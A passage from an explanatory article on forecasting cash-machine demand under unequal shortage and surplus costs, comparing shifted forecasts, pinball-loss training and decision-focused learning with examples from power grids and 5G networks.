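of the cost of an unbiased forecast, where $z$ is the standard normal quantile at the critical fraction. This is 9% when one error costs twice as much as the other and 56% at nine to one. A saving of 19.8% corresponds to a ratio of about three to one, if all stations are alike.

The \$5.1 million is an estimate, and probably slightly too high, because the researchers seem to have chosen how heavily to weight recent weeks using the same year of data on which they calculated the savings. Without that weighting or their correction for day-ahead forecasts, the figure is still \$4.7 million. Their straight cost lines also leave out the warehouse workers who, as they mention, can absorb a drop of up to 5% in parcels at no cost by volunteering to go home. They planned a live pilot in Italy for January 2025.

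Casadei and colleagues also correct the shift over time. They compare what each shift actually cost or saved with what they expected, and adjust for any bias in the original forecast or in the predicted costs. A bank could do the same for interest and emergency deliveries, whose costs it can look up afterwards, but not for customers who leave after finding a machine empty, because no invoice shows that cost.

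A constant shift gives every day the same margin, which is too large for calm days and too small for busy ones. Suppose the example machine has calm days with a standard deviation of 10,000 and busy days with 30,000, equally often. If a shortfall costs nine times as much as a surplus, the best constant shift is about 25,800. The machine then runs out on 0.5% of calm days and 20% of busy ones, and the average cost is about 42,100. Loading the mean would cost 79,800, and a separate margin for each kind of day would reduce that to 35,100, so the constant shift still gets 84% of the possible saving. A bank could get most of the rest by calculating one shift for paydays and another for other days, provided it has enough paydays on record.

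### Training through the decision

Electricity grids have to balance supply and demand at every moment, so their operators schedule power plants from a forecast and keep spare capacity, called *reserves*, for the errors. Dias Garcia, Street and colleagues (2021), in *Application-Driven Learning*, give a small example. A plant can generate up to 4 megawatt-hours in the next hour at \$10 each. Demand will be either 0 or 2, with equal probability, and each missing megawatt-hour costs \$100. Least squares gives a forecast of 1, the mean. The plant then always spends \$10 and half the time pays another \$100, so the average cost is \$60. For any forecast $\theta$ between 0 and 2, the average cost is

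$$10\,\theta + 0.5\times 100\,(2-\theta) = 100-40\,\theta.$$

A forecast of 1.1 costs \$56, and a forecast of 2 costs \$20. Demand is never 1 in this example, so the forecast with the lowest squared error is a level of demand that cannot occur.

Pinball loss would also have found the answer. An unneeded megawatt-hour wastes \$10, and a missing one costs \$100 less the \$10 that the plant didn't spend, so the ratio is nine to one and the 0.9 quantile of demand is 2. Training through the decision becomes useful when no such formula exists, for example because power has to travel over lines of limited capacity. Dias Garcia and colleagues then search for the forecasting parameters $\theta$ that minimise

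$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} G\bigl(z^*(\hat y_t(\theta)),\,y_t\bigr),$$

where $\hat y_t(\theta)$ is the forecast for hour $t$, $z^*$ is the schedule that the operator's software makes from it, and $G$ is what that schedule costs once the actual demand $y_t$ is known. The search starts from the least-squares forecast. It changes the parameters a little, reruns every past hour through the scheduling software, and continues from whichever parameters turn out cheaper.

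The researchers tested this on three standard model grids with simulated demand. They trained each forecast on 1,000 observations and evaluated it on 10,000 new ones. The ordinary method forecast demand by least squares and set reserves to cover 1.96 standard deviations of the forecast's errors in each direction.

| Connection points in the grid | Ordinary method | Only reserves trained on cost | Demand forecast and reserves trained on cost |
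|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 414.7 | 398.5 | 398.2 |
| 118 | 2,956 | 2,830 | 2,816 |
| 300 | 7,697 | 7,329 | 6,820 |

The full method cut costs by 4%, 5% and 11%. On the two smaller grids, nearly all the saving came from the reserves, and the demand forecast could stay unbiased. The rule of 1.96 standard deviations is not based on costs, so part of the gain comes from replacing an arbitrary margin. A bank could replace such a margin with a quantile of past errors. On the largest grid, though, also training the demand forecast more than doubled the saving.

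A full cassette or a shortage of vans is the cash-machine equivalent of the crowded power line. If a machine holds at most 120,000, forecasts of 130,000 and 160,000 lead to the same decision, so training through the decision would ignore the difference between them. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial on such methods, illustrates this with a choice between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather. The straight line that best fits the second route's past costs puts the switch between routes at the wrong point, but a line that fits much worse overall puts it in the right place and leads to nearly perfect decisions.

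The method needs a lot of computing, because every trial set of parameters requires new decisions for the whole training period. In a one-point grid with only 75 observations, an exact solution took nearly two hours on average, while the search described above took six seconds. On the larger grids the search often reached its 15-minute limit, while least squares took almost no time. *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (2025) describes computing time as a significant obstacle for such methods in general. Routing a fleet of cash vans is harder than scheduling power for an hour, so a bank would probably have to simplify the routing problem first.

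### When the costs or the users change

A model trained on one cost ratio gives the wrong forecast for another. If the example bank trains at nine to one and then learns that a shortfall costs 99 times as much as a surplus, its load of 125,600 costs about 120,300 a day, more than twice the minimum of 53,300. The bank must then retrain the model, whereas a bank that stored its past errors can calculate a new shift in seconds. *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting* (2021), on electricity demand, makes a similar criticism, that researchers usually define an asymmetric loss for one specific application. Being tied to one ratio matters a good deal for cash because the shortage cost is mostly a guess about customer loyalty, which the bank should expect to revise.

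High critical fractions also leave few informative days, as in the Bundesbank's records. With a year of data from the example machine, the standard error of the 0.99 quantile is about 3,900 if the bank reads the quantile directly off the records, and about 2,000 if it assumes a normal distribution and estimates the mean and standard deviation from all 365 days. Training through the decision also works poorly with too little data. In the simplest power grid, the fully trained forecast overfitted and did badly with 50 to 120 observations, and it reliably beat the ordinary method only with more than about 150.

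Other people who use the forecast can misread it. Suppose a bank has 100 machines like the one in the example and trains each forecast to give the 0.9 quantile. The forecasts add up to 12.56 million, and a vault manager who takes this for expected demand will order 2.56 million more than customers want on an average day. If demand at each machine is independent of the others, 10.26 million would be enough on nine days out of ten. Similarly, a branch manager who doesn't know that the forecast already contains a margin might add the usual 25,600. The machine would then hold 151,300 and cost 47% more than necessary.

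This second mistake is realistic. Dias Garcia and colleagues quote a report by California's grid operator, whose staff routinely raise the official demand forecast by hand because they worry about shortages. If the forecasting team trained on unequal costs without telling the staff, the grid would get the margin twice. A bank that shifts or trains its forecasts should therefore publish the mean next to the load and label both.

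### Forecasting first and applying the costs later

All three problems are smaller if the model forecasts the whole distribution of demand. The vault manager can use the mean and the branch manager the 0.9 quantile, and when the costs change, the bank can use a different quantile. But the bank then needs the forecast distribution to have the right shape, especially in the upper tail.

According to Liu's summary of the theory, training on the cost of decisions can do better when the model can't represent the real pattern of demand. When the model can, this training learns more slowly, because it discards information that doesn't affect the decision. For cash, a wrong model looks like a larger risk than slower learning at high critical fractions. Suppose a machine's demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10,000, but the bank assumes a normal one with the correct mean and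 standard deviation. At the 0.9 quantile the mistake costs almost nothing, because the two quantiles happen to be almost equal, at 22,800 and 23,000. At 0.99 the bank loads 33,300 instead of 46,100 and pays 29% more than the minimum. Reading the 0.99 quantile directly from a year of records would cost only about 3% more than the minimum. If demand really is normal, the direct method costs about 2% more than the minimum, and assuming normality costs 0.5% more.

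*Goal-oriented probabilistic forecasting for dynamic PRB allocation in 5G networks* (Larumbe-Lizarraga, Pereira and Vaca-Rubio, 2026) uses real mobile-network data to compare models that forecast how much radio capacity each antenna beam will need in every hour of the following week. The researchers penalized a shortfall nine times as heavily as a surplus. They trained the models on five weeks of data from 150 beams and tested them on 450 other beams in weeks 6 and 11. The models included two versions of DeepAR, the network from the Bundesbank study. One learned a normal distribution, whose 0.9 quantile then served as the forecast, and the other was trained directly on pinball loss at 0.9.

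| Model | Training | Cost in week 6 | Cost in week 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, point forecast | squared error | 0.133 | 0.135 |
| LSTM, 0.9 quantile | normal distribution | 0.081 | 0.139 |
| DeepAR, 0.9 quantile | normal distribution | 0.084 | 0.114 |
| DeepAR, 0.9 quantile | pinball loss at 0.9 | 0.082 | 0.121 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer, 0.9 quantile | pinball loss at several levels | 0.075 | 0.116 |

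Right after training, the DeepAR model trained on the cost of its errors was 2% cheaper. Five weeks later, when traffic had changed, it was 6% more expensive, mainly because it reserved far too much capacity. The researchers suggest that a model trained on pinball loss fits the quantiles of the training weeks too closely, and that a smooth distribution works better when traffic changes. One data set and two test weeks are too little to establish this, but the result is a reason to test forecasts on a period well after the training data.

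Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues emphasise that the transformer's errors cost 43.6% less than those of an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, trained on squared error. They call this LSTM their strongest simple baseline, but a seasonal ARIMA model had a lower cost, 0.117, and the transformer's saving against it was 36%. The training loss also explains less of the saving than the 43.6% figure suggests. In week 6, an LSTM that forecast a normal distribution, and was not trained on costs, had errors that cost 39% less than those of the LSTM that forecast a single number, but this advantage had disappeared by week 11.

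There seems to be no equally direct comparison for cash. In Vietnam, Phan and colleagues compared many models but applied the costs to finished forecasts in every case. *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics* (Abolghasemi and Bean, 2022), a small study of the power industry's methods, also proposes adjusting finished forecasts. It examines a contest in which entrants forecast the energy use of six buildings and the output of six solar installations, then scheduled classes and batteries for a month. More accurate forecasts tended to lead to lower costs, but Abolghasemi and Bean expected further savings from shifting the forecasts.

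A bank could run the missing comparison on records it already has. It would train the same network twice, once on the distribution of demand and once on pinball loss at its own critical fraction. It would then make a third forecast by shifting the mean of the first. The test should start some months after the training data end and include at least one major holiday. If the version trained on costs is only 2% cheaper, as it was in the first test of the radio network, the bank may prefer the distribution, because its estimate of the shortage cost will probably change next year.
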